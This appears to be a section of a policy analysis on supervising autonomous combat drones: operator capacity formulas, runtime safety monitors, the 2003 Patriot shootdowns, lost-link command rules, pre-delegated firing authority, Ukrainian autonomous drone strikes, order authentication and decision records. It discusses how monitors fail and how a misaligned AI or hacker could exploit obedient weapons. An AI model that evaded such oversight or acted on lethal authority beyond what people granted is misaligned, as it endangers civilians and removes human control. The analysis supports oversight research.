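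The time to notice a problem depends partly on how many aircraft a person has to watch. The usual starting point for estimating a sensible number is a formula from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably well without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. The number of robots that one person can run, called fan-out, is

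fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each aircraft can go 120 seconds without attention (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of it, the flight lead can attend to four others while the first operates alone, and so can manage five in total. If combat cuts the neglect time to 40 seconds, the total falls to 2.3, or about two. The flight lead in the invented mission could therefore manage all four aircraft during a quiet search but only two in a fight, even with the same aircraft and software.

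Even these numbers are too high. Five aircraft at 30 seconds each fill the whole 150-second cycle, so the flight lead has no time to rest, look out of the window or fly the fighter. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below 70% would limit the flight lead to three aircraft in the quiet search and one in combat.

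Cummings and Mitchell also corrected the formula. An aircraft that needs help may have to wait, either because the operator is helping another one or because the operator hasn't noticed. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a wait of 30 seconds, one operator can handle three aircraft in the quiet search instead of five. In combat the limit is about 1.7, so one operator cannot handle two aircraft.

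Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect in a simulation where each operator supervised four unmanned aircraft attacking enemy air defences. The aircraft already had routes and targets, and the operator replanned when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators didn't realise that an aircraft needed them, a lapse that can last from seconds to minutes. When the software handled almost everything and left only exceptions to the human, capacity still fell by 36%. More automation shortened the queue but didn't ensure that operators were paying attention. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

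Some recent experiments look much more encouraging. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes field exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which one person commanded a swarm of more than 100 ground and air vehicles. Adams told Oregon State University (2024) that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions. Such brief overload is tolerable if nothing irreversible happens during it. In the invented mission, however, the request for the tanker and the turn of aircraft 4 are only five minutes apart, so a single period of overload could cover both.

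Pilots of Wing's delivery drones also coped well, keeping good to very good awareness however many drones were flying. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) concludes that this debunks the theory that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse. The result seems sound for parcel delivery, where nobody was jamming or shooting at the drones. A reliable drone on a routine delivery can go a very long time without attention, so the formula itself would allow one pilot a great many of them.

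The number of aircraft can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked them what colour of drone had disappeared. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, people's reported workload tended to stay high, as if they were still dealing with the larger group. Sudden increases of eight or more drones made them less accurate. The participants were volunteers watching dots, not officers in battle, and the effects of small changes were modest. Still, the results suggest that the flight lead may feel little relief at minute 40, one minute after two of the four aircraft have left.

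Public evidence shows fighter pilots controlling only a few drones each. An F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58As in a training event at Eglin, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in October 2026. The US Air Force said in January 2025 that one fighter could control more drones than it had previously thought, but the number is secret (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*).

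Greg Search, the test pilot, says the number of drones he can fly at once depends on the job. He can fly one if he is landing a jet with a joystick, but could perhaps handle hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage one command every five minutes. A drone with a neglect time of 40 seconds would spend more than four of those minutes doing its job badly or waiting for help.

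### The wrong turn and the manual

In autumn 2025, Search's job was to take control of a YFQ-42A if the mission software needed overriding. He says one keystroke changed him from a pilot into "something like a dog handler". An expert was on call in case the software did something odd.

When the software turned the wrong way on its first live flight, Search could order the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned beforehand. As for the time condition, the team had made much of the decision before take-off. Search points out that a combat pilot won't have such controlled conditions or an expert to call.

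Search, a test pilot, argues that an autonomous aircraft's behaviour can be both surprising and correct. In an ordinary aircraft, a surprise usually means a malfunction, and the crew fixes it or falls back on known limits. But an air force buys autonomous software partly because it can find solutions that its operators haven't thought of. If operators reject everything they don't understand, Search warns, the Air Force will have paid billions of dollars for just another drone.

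His remedy is a manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. The Air Force already has manuals of this type for flight testing and for evacuating the wounded, which cover a mission rather than a model of aircraft. The new one would work roughly as follows:

1. It would break a mission into tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon's release, and grade each by how hard it is for the software rather than for a human.
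2. It would express the risk as a probability. Operators would get a map of how reliably the software had done each task in simulators, and would check whether the day's conditions and sensor data resembled those it had trained on.
3. It would count the operator's attention as part of the difficulty. A task that needs a command every minute would get a worse grade if the pilot can send one only every five minutes.

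The manual would also state what operators are responsible for as conditions change. Search thinks a line like "expect the unexpected" in each aircraft's manual would be too vague to use, and that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the wrong place for such detail.

The third step is probably the most valuable. The fan-out formula treats neglect time as a property of the aircraft and its task, and an air force could easily publish one number per aircraft. Search would require planners to compare how often the software needs a human with how often that human is free.

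The second step is harder than he suggests, as he partly admits. A simulator can show how often the software stays inside a rectangle, but the most dangerous surprises may come from situations nobody thought to simulate. A software update could also make earlier probability estimates wrong.

### The case against tolerating surprise

Search's view faces a legal objection. Before a country fields a weapon, lawyers have to review whether it can be used lawfully. The Lieber Institute argues that a meaningful review of an autonomous aircraft depends on whether people can reasonably predict, explain and trace its behaviour. A lawyer can't approve behaviour that nobody expected. Search could answer that a reviewer needs to predict only that the aircraft will stay within certain limits, and that it may surprise people inside them. That answer works well for a search pattern, but less well for deciding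 which lorry to report as a launcher.

The aircraft's maneuvers also affect other crews, who rely on it to stay in its block of airspace. A turn that suits one aircraft's task may force a dozen pilots to get out of its way. They can't judge whether the turn is justified because they don't know what task the software is carrying out.

A flight lead who has seen ten strange turns work out well may also become too tolerant, and wait several seconds too long to intervene when the eleventh goes wrong. Olsen and Goodrich noted the opposite problem, that people who distrust a robot intervene much sooner, which reduces the number they can run. If a nervous flight lead checks each aircraft every 60 seconds when it could go for 120, fan-out (the number of aircraft the lead can run) falls from five to three. The Air Force can't correct either error simply by telling pilots to be more open-minded.

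At minute 40, Search would have the flight lead consider whether the turn makes sense. It partly does, because two aircraft have left, an aircraft must watch the launcher, and sending aircraft 4 keeps the total distance flown as low as possible. A critic would have the flight lead abort the turn first and find out the reason afterwards, because aircraft 4 is heading for people's homes with missiles too large to use near them.

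The probabilities from Search can help to choose between these. Suppose simulator runs show that 80% of the software's surprising turns are sound and 20% are faults. Over empty desert, where wrongly stopping and wrongly carrying on might do equal harm, the flight lead should abort only if the chance of a fault is above 50%, and so should let the aircraft continue. Near the village the threshold is 9%, so the flight lead should intervene, even though the software is probably right.

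Instead of aborting, the flight lead can order aircraft 4 to come no closer than 10 kilometres to the launcher without permission. The aircraft is 35 kilometres away, so this gives the flight lead 100 seconds to find out what is going on, and does no harm if the turn was sound. In that time the flight lead can learn that aircraft 3 and 4 have swapped tasks, remember the large warheads and swap the tasks back. If aircraft 4 ignores the limit, that is strong evidence of a fault, and the flight lead should take over.

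A sensible rule would be to tolerate surprising routes inside known limits, and to stop surprises that involve weapons, other aircraft's airspace or civilians.

### Monitors that act by themselves

Some interventions have to happen faster than any person can manage, so runtime assurance assigns them to a separate program called a monitor. The mission software proposes each manoeuvre, and the monitor, which is simpler, checks it against set limits. If the manoeuvre would break a limit, the monitor blocks it and switches to a safe alternative, such as a level turn away from the danger. Engineers have to prove that the monitor and the safe alternative work, and both can be fairly short programs. This spares them from having to prove that the mission software will always behave well, which may be impossible if it learned by trial and error.

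The monitors in Shield AI's Hivemind follow ASTM F3269-21, a standard for this technique. They keep running in poor conditions and record what they do.

One way to build such a limit is a control barrier function. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) describes an autopilot that used these functions to keep its aircraft from damage while the human identified ships. Its simpler counterpart relied on the human to step in. The basic idea is that an aircraft may approach a forbidden zone only at a speed in proportion to its remaining distance:

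closing speed ≤ k × distance to the zone

Suppose k is 0.1 per second and aircraft 4 flies at 250 metres a second. At 5 kilometres from the zone around the village, the rule limits the aircraft's speed towards the zone to 500 metres a second, which has no effect. At 1 kilometre the limit is 100 metres a second, so the aircraft has to turn until it is flying mostly alongside the zone. At the edge the limit is zero. The aircraft turns away smoothly, without anyone having to notice anything.

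The monitor can't check whether the limit is in the right place. If the map shows the village 2 kilometres from its real position, the monitor will protect the wrong area. It also can't check whether the vehicle below is a launcher or a lorry, or whether watching it still serves the commander's objective. A flight that breaks no limit may therefore still be pointless or help to kill the wrong people.

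Limits can also conflict. If aircraft 4 can avoid aircraft 3 only by crossing into the zone around the village, one monitor triggers a turn that another blocks. Avoiding the collision should probably take priority, since a brief crossing without firing harms nobody, but a person has to make that decision before take-off. The Lieber Institute adds that a company's secret algorithms are hard to validate for use under jamming, and that operators may still trust the software too much.

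Runtime assurance should take over the interventions that humans are too slow to make, giving them more time for the others. If an air force used it to justify giving each pilot twice as many aircraft, the pilots would lose much of that extra time.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people had the power to prevent two mistaken attacks but did not use it in time. American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles from the ground at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

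The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, almost certainly because its equipment had lost power without the airmen knowing. The battery fired in self-defence, and both men aboard died.

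The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A minute would have been enough for a veto, so the failure was in the second term of the time condition, because the crew noticed the track but did not understand what it was.

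The British inquiry found that crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. It also found that the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was far too broad, because engineers had based it on weapons from around the world rather than on those Iraq had. US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", within its procedures and rules of engagement and without negligence (American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The two investigations' findings are compatible, because the crew followed the rules and the British inquiry listed those rules among the causes.

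On 2 April, several people had a chance to stop the second attack. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier when one Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. Because the reports seemed to confirm one another, the operators became "increasingly confident", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and White was killed.

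Giving more people the right to abort would have made little difference here, because everyone who might have used it believed the same thing. The right is most useful to someone with different information, such as an air traffic controller who knew that two Navy jets were on their way home.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that the Patriot had been a substantial success against the missiles it was there to stop. It engaged all nine that threatened its defended areas, and none did any damage. Its largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very small error rate could be expected to kill somebody. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would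 require new software, displays and training.

The Cove, an Australian Army website, drew lessons from the loss of the Tornado for the army's new air-defence missiles. Friendly fire has remained a problem long after the Patriot software of 2003. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down an American F/A-18F during operations against the Houthis in Yemen (TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

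Even with more control, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have lacked information they needed. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had access to the wider picture of the airspace.

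## Command when the link is lost or the orders cannot be trusted

A command model is resilient if every decision right still has a lawful holder, or lapses safely, after the loss of a person, a post or a link. In the invented mission, an enemy might shoot down the flight lead, destroy the operations centre or jam the link to aircraft 3. The model could be resilient even if the mission then failed. For example, if all four aircraft flew home whenever the radio failed, the model would be resilient but of little use. It would not be resilient if an aircraft went on attacking when nobody had the authority to stop it, however many launchers were destroyed.

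A command right can lapse safely if the mission does not require anyone to hold it. The right to release a weapon can usually lapse because nobody will then fire, but the right to recall the aircraft can lapse safely only if the aircraft will return without an order.

### Passing on control but not command

The US Air Force long described its method as centralised control and decentralised execution, in which a headquarters directs the aircraft and crews decide how to carry out their missions. In *Resilient Command and Control*, Hostage and Broadwell (2014) pointed out that nobody had challenged American communications in Iraq, Afghanistan or Libya, and expected a stronger enemy to do so. Hostage had commanded US Central Command's air forces.

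One proposal is for centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. A single air component commander keeps command of the campaign's aircraft. Control, the hour-to-hour work of directing them, can move to a smaller headquarters or a radar aircraft. Crews still decide how to fly their missions.

A commander can transfer control by order, for example by handing a quiet sector to a smaller headquarters so that the main one can concentrate on heavier fighting. Control can also pass without an order, as when a radar aircraft's crew hears nothing from the operations centre for a set time and takes over under rules the commander laid down beforehand. If the break lasts minutes or hours, the crew keeps to the current air tasking order. After more than a day, units could start on a series of orders the headquarters had prepared in advance. After many days or weeks, isolated units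 could combine into larger ones.

None of this transfers command. Hostage and Broadwell write that distributed control "absolutely does not delegate command authorities or command responsibilities". If the operations centre stops responding in the invented mission, a radar aircraft's crew might take over the duty officer's right to send two aircraft to the tanker. The air component commander would still be accountable for that arrangement, and the crew wouldn't gain the right to validate targets unless the rules gave it to them.

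Hostage and Broadwell also describe two pilots who each lead a group of F-35s. One takes off already authorized to start the fighting. The other is on a politically sensitive mission and must wait for a "go" call. If the call never comes, she may defend herself and other friendly forces, but she may not attack, whatever the enemy is doing. Losing radio contact doesn't expand her authority, and the same should hold for an autonomous aircraft.

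Butler and colleagues would transfer command as well as control. The units of a new task force would map their communications, and the unit with the most working connections would take command, with the next most connected as its deputy. A captain at the centre of the network could then command a more senior officer at its edge. They are right that an officer who can't reach anyone isn't in command in practice. But jamming could split the task force into two groups, each with its own best-connected unit and so its own commander. Hostage and Broadwell's rule seems safer where weapons are involved. Two crews might still end up controlling different aircraft, but both would be following one commander's orders and limits.

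Both schemes rely on a trained person at the far end of the broken link. Aircraft 3 has nobody aboard, so people have to decide before take-off what it will do.

### What a cut-off aircraft can do

Suppose the flight lead has assigned aircraft 3 to watch the launcher near the village. At minute 50 the link to the aircraft drops out. The software first has to determine whether the link is lost or only interrupted. If it waits only five seconds, the aircraft will abandon its task whenever the signal drops briefly, but a ten-minute wait would leave the aircraft unsupervised for all that time. Two minutes might be a reasonable compromise. During that time the aircraft keeps watching the launcher but can't fire.

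After that, aircraft 3 has four choices, and the simplest is to return to base. This saves the aircraft but gives up the launcher. The route home needs as much planning as the mission, because a fault that disables the radio may also disable the equipment that identifies the aircraft as friendly. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had probably suffered such a failure. If aircraft 3 flies home at a height and along a path that every air-defence crew has been given in advance, those crews have a second way to recognise it.

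The aircraft could instead hold, which means circling at a planned point until contact returns. Holding suits short interruptions, but fuel limits how long it can last. If aircraft 3 has fuel for 60 minutes, needs 30 to get home and must keep 10 in reserve, it can hold for 20 minutes. An enemy may also notice an aircraft that keeps flying the same circle.

If the aircraft continues without weapons, it can keep filming the launcher. The pictures are useful at the time only if aircraft 4 can receive them over a short-range link and pass them on, but they might still show later where the launcher went. The aircraft should also stay in its assigned block of airspace, because nobody can warn other crews if it leaves.

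The last choice is to continue with limited weapons. Unlike the others, it could still let aircraft 3 stop a missile from reaching the port, but at the risk of killing somebody by mistake.

An air force can combine these choices. Aircraft 3 might watch for two minutes, hold for ten and then go home. That is probably the right plan for an aircraft beside a village. The launcher may escape, but the flight lead can send aircraft 4 to look for it.

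### A permission that waits for the link to fail

Under the mission's rules, the right to release weapons lapses if the flight lead can't use it. To let aircraft 3 fire after minute 50, a commander would have to write an exception before take-off. Such a pre-delegated authority differs from ordinary advance permission because it has no effect while the link works. It might look like this:

- Granted by: the air component commander, with the targeting officer's agreement.
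- Starts when: aircraft 3 has received no genuine message for two minutes.
- Area: a square of empty desert, 10 by 10 kilometres, on the eastern edge of the search area.
- Target class: a launcher of one named model that is raising its missile to fire.
- Weapon: one missile with the smaller warhead.
- Expires: ten minutes after the last report of where civilians and friendly troops are, and in any case at minute 90.
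- Cancelled by: a person or another vehicle within 300 metres of the launcher, a sensor fault, doubt about the aircraft's own position, or any genuine message from a controller.
- Afterwards: the aircraft flies home by the planned route, makes its weapons safe and keeps its images.

The ten minutes is the distance to the nearest people divided by the fastest speed at which they are likely to travel. The village is 10 kilometres from the square, so a car doing 60 kilometres an hour could arrive in ten minutes. A friendly patrol 5 kilometres away can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, so it could also arrive in ten minutes.

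The time limit on the authority to fire has to run from the last report, not from the loss of the link. If the last report on the patrol reached aircraft 3 at minute 46, a ten-minute authority expires at minute 56. By the time the aircraft has spent two minutes confirming that the link has gone and two more flying 30 kilometres to the square, only two of the ten minutes remain.

Extending it would be risky, because the area in which the patrol could be grows with the square of the time:

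| Minutes since the last report | Distance the patrol may have driven | Area in which it could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 km | 3 km² |
| 5 | 2.5 km | 20 km² |
| 10 | 5 km | 79 km² |
| 20 | 10 km | 314 km² |

Extending the permission from ten minutes to twenty would roughly quadruple the area in which aircraft 3 might encounter friendly forces. Hostage and Broadwell saw a similar problem in shared battlefield data, and wanted systems to filter out or flag outdated information.

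The cancelling conditions cover only changes that the aircraft can detect. Aircraft 3's camera may show a bus that stops beside the launcher, but it can't show that two governments agreed a ceasefire at minute 53, and the aircraft can't receive the news. Only the expiry time protects anyone in that case, so it should be short even when the desert looks empty.

Jamming should not give the aircraft more freedom than a commander deliberately wrote down for it. Otherwise, an enemy could remove the human from the decision by jamming the link. In the invented mission, a two-minute permission covering one square of desert may not be worth that risk. The case for such a permission would be stronger over open sea, where planners know the position of every ship and nothing on the surface moves quickly.

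### The advance control directive

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt proposes a fuller document for this purpose, called an advance control directive. It would govern an autonomous system whenever people can't step in because events move too fast or the system is out of contact.

The directive would describe the aircraft and its weaknesses, the conditions it may operate in, the missions it may fly and the laws that apply. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, state what the manufacturer and the commander are each responsible for, and require records for later review. Before signing, the commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulator would slow down very fast decisions and speed up very slow ones, so that a person could consider each at a human pace.

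Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt notes that lawyers give more weight to a directive that follows several well-informed conversations with doctors than to one that follows only one, and argues that a commander's signature should likewise count for little if the staff left out many of the facts.

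Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that nobody discussed. War is at least as unpredictable. She answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for, and that the machine will keep to what was agreed. The first point is sound and supports a short, narrow authority like the one above. The second could be a drawback, because aircraft 3 will carry out the plan exactly, even where an officer could see that it no longer fits and depart from it.

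A deeper weakness of the comparison is that a patient consents to risks to their own body, while a commander decides about other people. Devitt considers the related objection that commanders aren't putting themselves at risk, and replies that they may face legal consequences and lasting moral injury. That gives commanders a reason to take care, but a medical directive gets its authority from the patient's consent, and the people in the village haven't consented.

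The law of war has never required the consent of the people near a target, so a directive could be lawful without it. But its authority would come from the commander's appointment and the law, and thorough planning couldn't make an unlawful attack acceptable. A closer medical comparison might be the standing orders that let a paramedic give certain drugs without phoning a doctor. In that case one person also decides in advance about others, and the orders cover a short list of conditions and doses, although the paramedic can see when a patient doesn't fit the list.

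Devitt writes that planning will be as much about what systems won't do as about what they will. Medical directives also began mainly as refusals of treatment. Setting prohibitions may be the best use of her idea, because a commander can say with far more confidence what aircraft 3 must never do alone than what it should attack.

### How drones in Ukraine finish an attack

Ukrainian and Russian forces face jamming every day, and many of their drones no longer need a link for the last part of an attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator, explained the usual method in an interview summarised in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The operator finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software then keeps it in view and corrects the drone's flight until impact, even if the operator loses both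 the video feed and control of the drone.

Perennial Autonomy's Hornet is one drone that works this way. It connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, but the signal can drop out in a steep dive. Ukrainian forces used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Valle (2026) found in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that operators still flew the drones by hand until software took over for the last stretch of the flight.

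In these attacks a person has already chosen the target, identified it and decided to strike, so the software only has to hit it. The decision is only seconds old, which leaves little time for the situation to change. A bus could still drive up in those seconds, but the danger is small compared with that of a permission that lasts ten minutes. Once the link drops, though, the operator can no longer call the drone off, even if a child runs into view.

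In other attacks, more time passes between the human decision and the explosion. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in lorries near Russian air bases. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal continued along programmed routes and struck their assigned targets. Planners had chosen those targets before launch, which is easier to do for a parked bomber than for a launcher that moves.

In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps described a campaign against Russian supply lorries up to 250 kilometres away. Commanders give each unit a section of road, and intelligence staff say which vehicles and cargoes matter most. The drones fly there in "hunting mode". Their software can recognise a lorry and attack it without an operator, which lets a unit launch several at once. But the officer said his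 unit's policy is that the operator decides whether to strike. This safeguard is a rule that people follow, and the technology would let them drop it when jamming is bad.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in about mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own link, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without a human deciding on each target. Ukraine hasn't confirmed this. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the country officially fields no fully autonomous weapons and bans AI in the final stage of an interception. A ban that broad would be hard to reconcile with the final-stage guidance that Ukrainian officers openly describe.

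Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI pick a drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. These findings are good evidence that the drone could recognise objects by itself, but weaker evidence that no person had chosen the petrol station.

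More recently, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, said that Russian drones knocked off target by Ukrainian defences over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). If so, the drones are still authorised to detonate after losing the target that someone chose for them. A safe rule would end that authorisation when a drone can no longer reach its target and require it to disarm its warhead.

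Most of these drones fly one way, so a unit that calls off an attack may lose the drone anyway. A reusable aircraft such as aircraft 3 can return and try again the next day. Ukrainian practice is therefore good evidence that software can finish an attack after a person has chosen the target, but it is a weak reason to let a reusable aircraft keep searching for targets without human direction.

### Genuine orders and lawful orders

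An aircraft that is still in contact may receive a false order. Authentication checks that a message comes from the person it names and that nobody has altered it. The sender's equipment uses a secret key to add a digital signature, which the aircraft's software verifies. Each message also includes a number and a time, so the software can reject an old order that somebody has sent again. The software then checks whether the sender has the right to give that order. It should reject even a genuine order to fire from the ground operator, who has no right to release weapons.

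If any check fails, the aircraft should act as if it had received no message. When contact returns after a loss, it should check the first order as strictly as any other. Keys also need expiry dates, because an aircraft that has lost contact can't receive notice that headquarters has cancelled a captured pilot's key.

Authentication can't show that an order is a good one. If the flight lead and the targeting officer both sign an order to attack the village clinic, every signature is valid. In a human force, somebody further down might refuse. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that autonomous weapons remove this protection. The article is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, and its argument goes roughly like this:

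1. Armed forces work because people at each level turn broad orders into narrower ones and mostly obey.
2. People can also question an order, delay it or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order doesn't automatically reach everyone.
3. Machines that obey perfectly won't do this.
4. As machines replace people, fewer and fewer points control a decisive share of the force.
5. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned AI system then needs to control only one or a few of those points.

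Torges treats collaborative combat aircraft as an early case because they replace human wingmen who could have hesitated. To see why this loss might matter, suppose an unlawful order must pass through five officers, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing it. The order gets through about 33% of the time. If software that always obeys replaces four of the officers, the order gets through 80% of the time.

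Real officers don't decide independently, and soldiers have carried out many atrocities without refusing. But even rare refusals can matter greatly. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to alert his superiors when a computer wrongly reported an American missile launch. Keating (2026) describes this case in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* while warning against too much faith in human checks. The second and third premises therefore seem right. The fourth is a forecast. A flight lead with four aircraft doesn't control a decisive share of anything, and people still have to fuel and arm each jet. Ground crews could refuse, though they would seldom know enough about the target to have a reason.

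Torges borrows three safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons, including integrity and containment. *Integrity* means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which authentication and well-protected equipment are meant to ensure. *Containment* limits the damage if one point fails. In the invented mission, the flight lead's tablet should be able to command only these four aircraft, and the duty officer's console should be able to withdraw only two. Containment also means avoiding any single weakness that every aircraft shares. Having two types of jet and several software suppliers helps the American programme do this, but they connect through a common government standard, which needs especially careful protection.

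*Soundness* is a check on the people at the top. It may require more than one person to approve an order, or let a subordinate refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which limits it. The prediction is convincing because in the United States the president alone can order a nuclear attack, while the crews who handle the weapons must follow two-person rules.

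Software could reject some orders automatically. Aircraft 3 might reject any order to fire within 3 kilometres of the village unless the targeting officer had approved that particular shot. This would be an effective check only if neither the flight lead nor the commanders above could switch it off. The restriction would also sometimes block a lawful order, so somebody outside the mission would need the authority to lift it.

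Integrity and containment can also conflict with resilience. Each successor who can take over aircraft 3 reduces the chance that it will be left without a controller. But each also holds a key that they could misuse or an enemy could capture. An air force should therefore give most successors only the rights to stop an attack and bring the aircraft home.

### Two people or one

A two-person rule requires two people to approve an act separately before it can happen. This takes time, and the rule fails if either person is out of reach. Nuclear planners are familiar with this problem. American doctrine requires nuclear command to be timely as well as secure, and in some scenarios leaders would have only minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

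Suppose that each approver wrongly accepts a bad order one time in twenty and is within reach 90% of the time. If their mistakes and absences are independent, the choices compare like this:

| Rule | Bad order gets through when everyone is in reach | Enough approvers are in reach |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 90% |
| Two out of two | 0.25% | 81% |
| Any two out of three | 0.7% | 97% |

A two-person rule with a third person who can stand in is safer than relying on one person, and approval is more likely to be available when needed. But jamming may cut off all three officers at once, and if they all see the same wrong information, they may make the same mistake. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says in its proposals for military AI that an approver who doesn't understand why the software recommended a strike can't meaningfully authorise it. A second signature from someone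 who doesn't understand the recommendation either adds little.

The invented mission already comes close to a two-person rule, because the targeting officer validates the launcher and the flight lead permits the shot. The aircraft's software could require both signatures before firing, which would add no delay beyond the time the two decisions already take. If a missile is coming at the formation, there may not be time for even one signature. One person should always be enough to order an abort.

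A second approval matters most for orders that widen what the aircraft may do, such as removing the limit around the village, changing the software's built-in refusals or issuing a pre-delegated authority. Most of these orders can wait or should be given before take-off, when a second officer's approval takes a few minutes. If nobody has signed the pre-delegated authority by take-off, aircraft 3 should leave without it and return at minute 62 if the link is still down.

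## Recording decisions and reviewing them

By the time someone finds the destroyed truck in the hypothetical mission, the four aircraft may be back in their hangars or wrecked, and the flight lead may misremember a busy 90 minutes. An investigator will depend on whatever data the air force decided before take-off to store.

### Logs, traces and decision records

A flight-data log stores the aircraft's position, speed, height, fuel and weapon releases, usually several times a second. A software trace stores what the program computed, such as the plans it compared and the score it gave each one. A decision record shows who or what made each decision, when, on what information and under whose authority.

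Aircraft 4's log would show that it turned towards the village at minute 40. The trace would show that swapping tasks with aircraft 3 shortened the total distance flown. Only a decision record would show that nobody had approved aircraft 4 for a task near civilians.

A decision record is harder to make than a log because it combines data from the aircraft, the flight lead's tablet and the operations centre, and their clocks must agree. Suppose the flight lead approves a shot and the missile launches three seconds later. If the tablet's clock is five seconds fast, the approval will appear to come after the launch.

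The Institute for National Strategic Studies has published a command model called SYNTHComm, in which a continuous archive would record how the system functioned, its sequence of decisions and the operator's inputs. Reviewers would use the archive to study tactics and check compliance with the law. This list of records is a good start, but it doesn't include what the operator saw.

### The entry for minute 20

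When aircraft 2 reports the launcher, the flight lead has to decide whether it should keep watching or go on searching. The entry might look like this, with times in minutes and seconds:

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Order in force | Keep missiles off the port until minute 90; stay 3 km from the village; no shot without permission | Was the aircraft still doing what the commander wanted? |
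| Software version | Mission software 4.2, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 | Which other aircraft might make the same choice? |
| Sensor evidence | Infrared pictures from 20:02 and 20:09; the second shows two people beside the vehicle | Was there enough evidence to recognise a launcher, or to notice people? |
| Proposal and confidence | "Launcher", 0.88; circle it | Did a mistake begin with the software or with a person? |
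| What the flight lead was shown | The 20:02 picture and the word "launcher", from 20:14 to 20:25 | Could the flight lead have known about the people? |
| Act | Flight lead pressed "keep watching" at 20:25 | Did a person choose this, or did a timer run out? |
| Authority claimed | Flight lead's right to reassign aircraft within the hunt | Was it the flight lead's decision to make? |

Suppose a missile kills the two people, whom the flight lead never mentioned to the targeting officer. If the record lacked the fifth row, the flight lead would look careless, because the aircraft had photographed the people 16 seconds before the button press. The fifth row shows that the tablet was still displaying the older picture, so a reviewer can see that the air force needs to fix the display.

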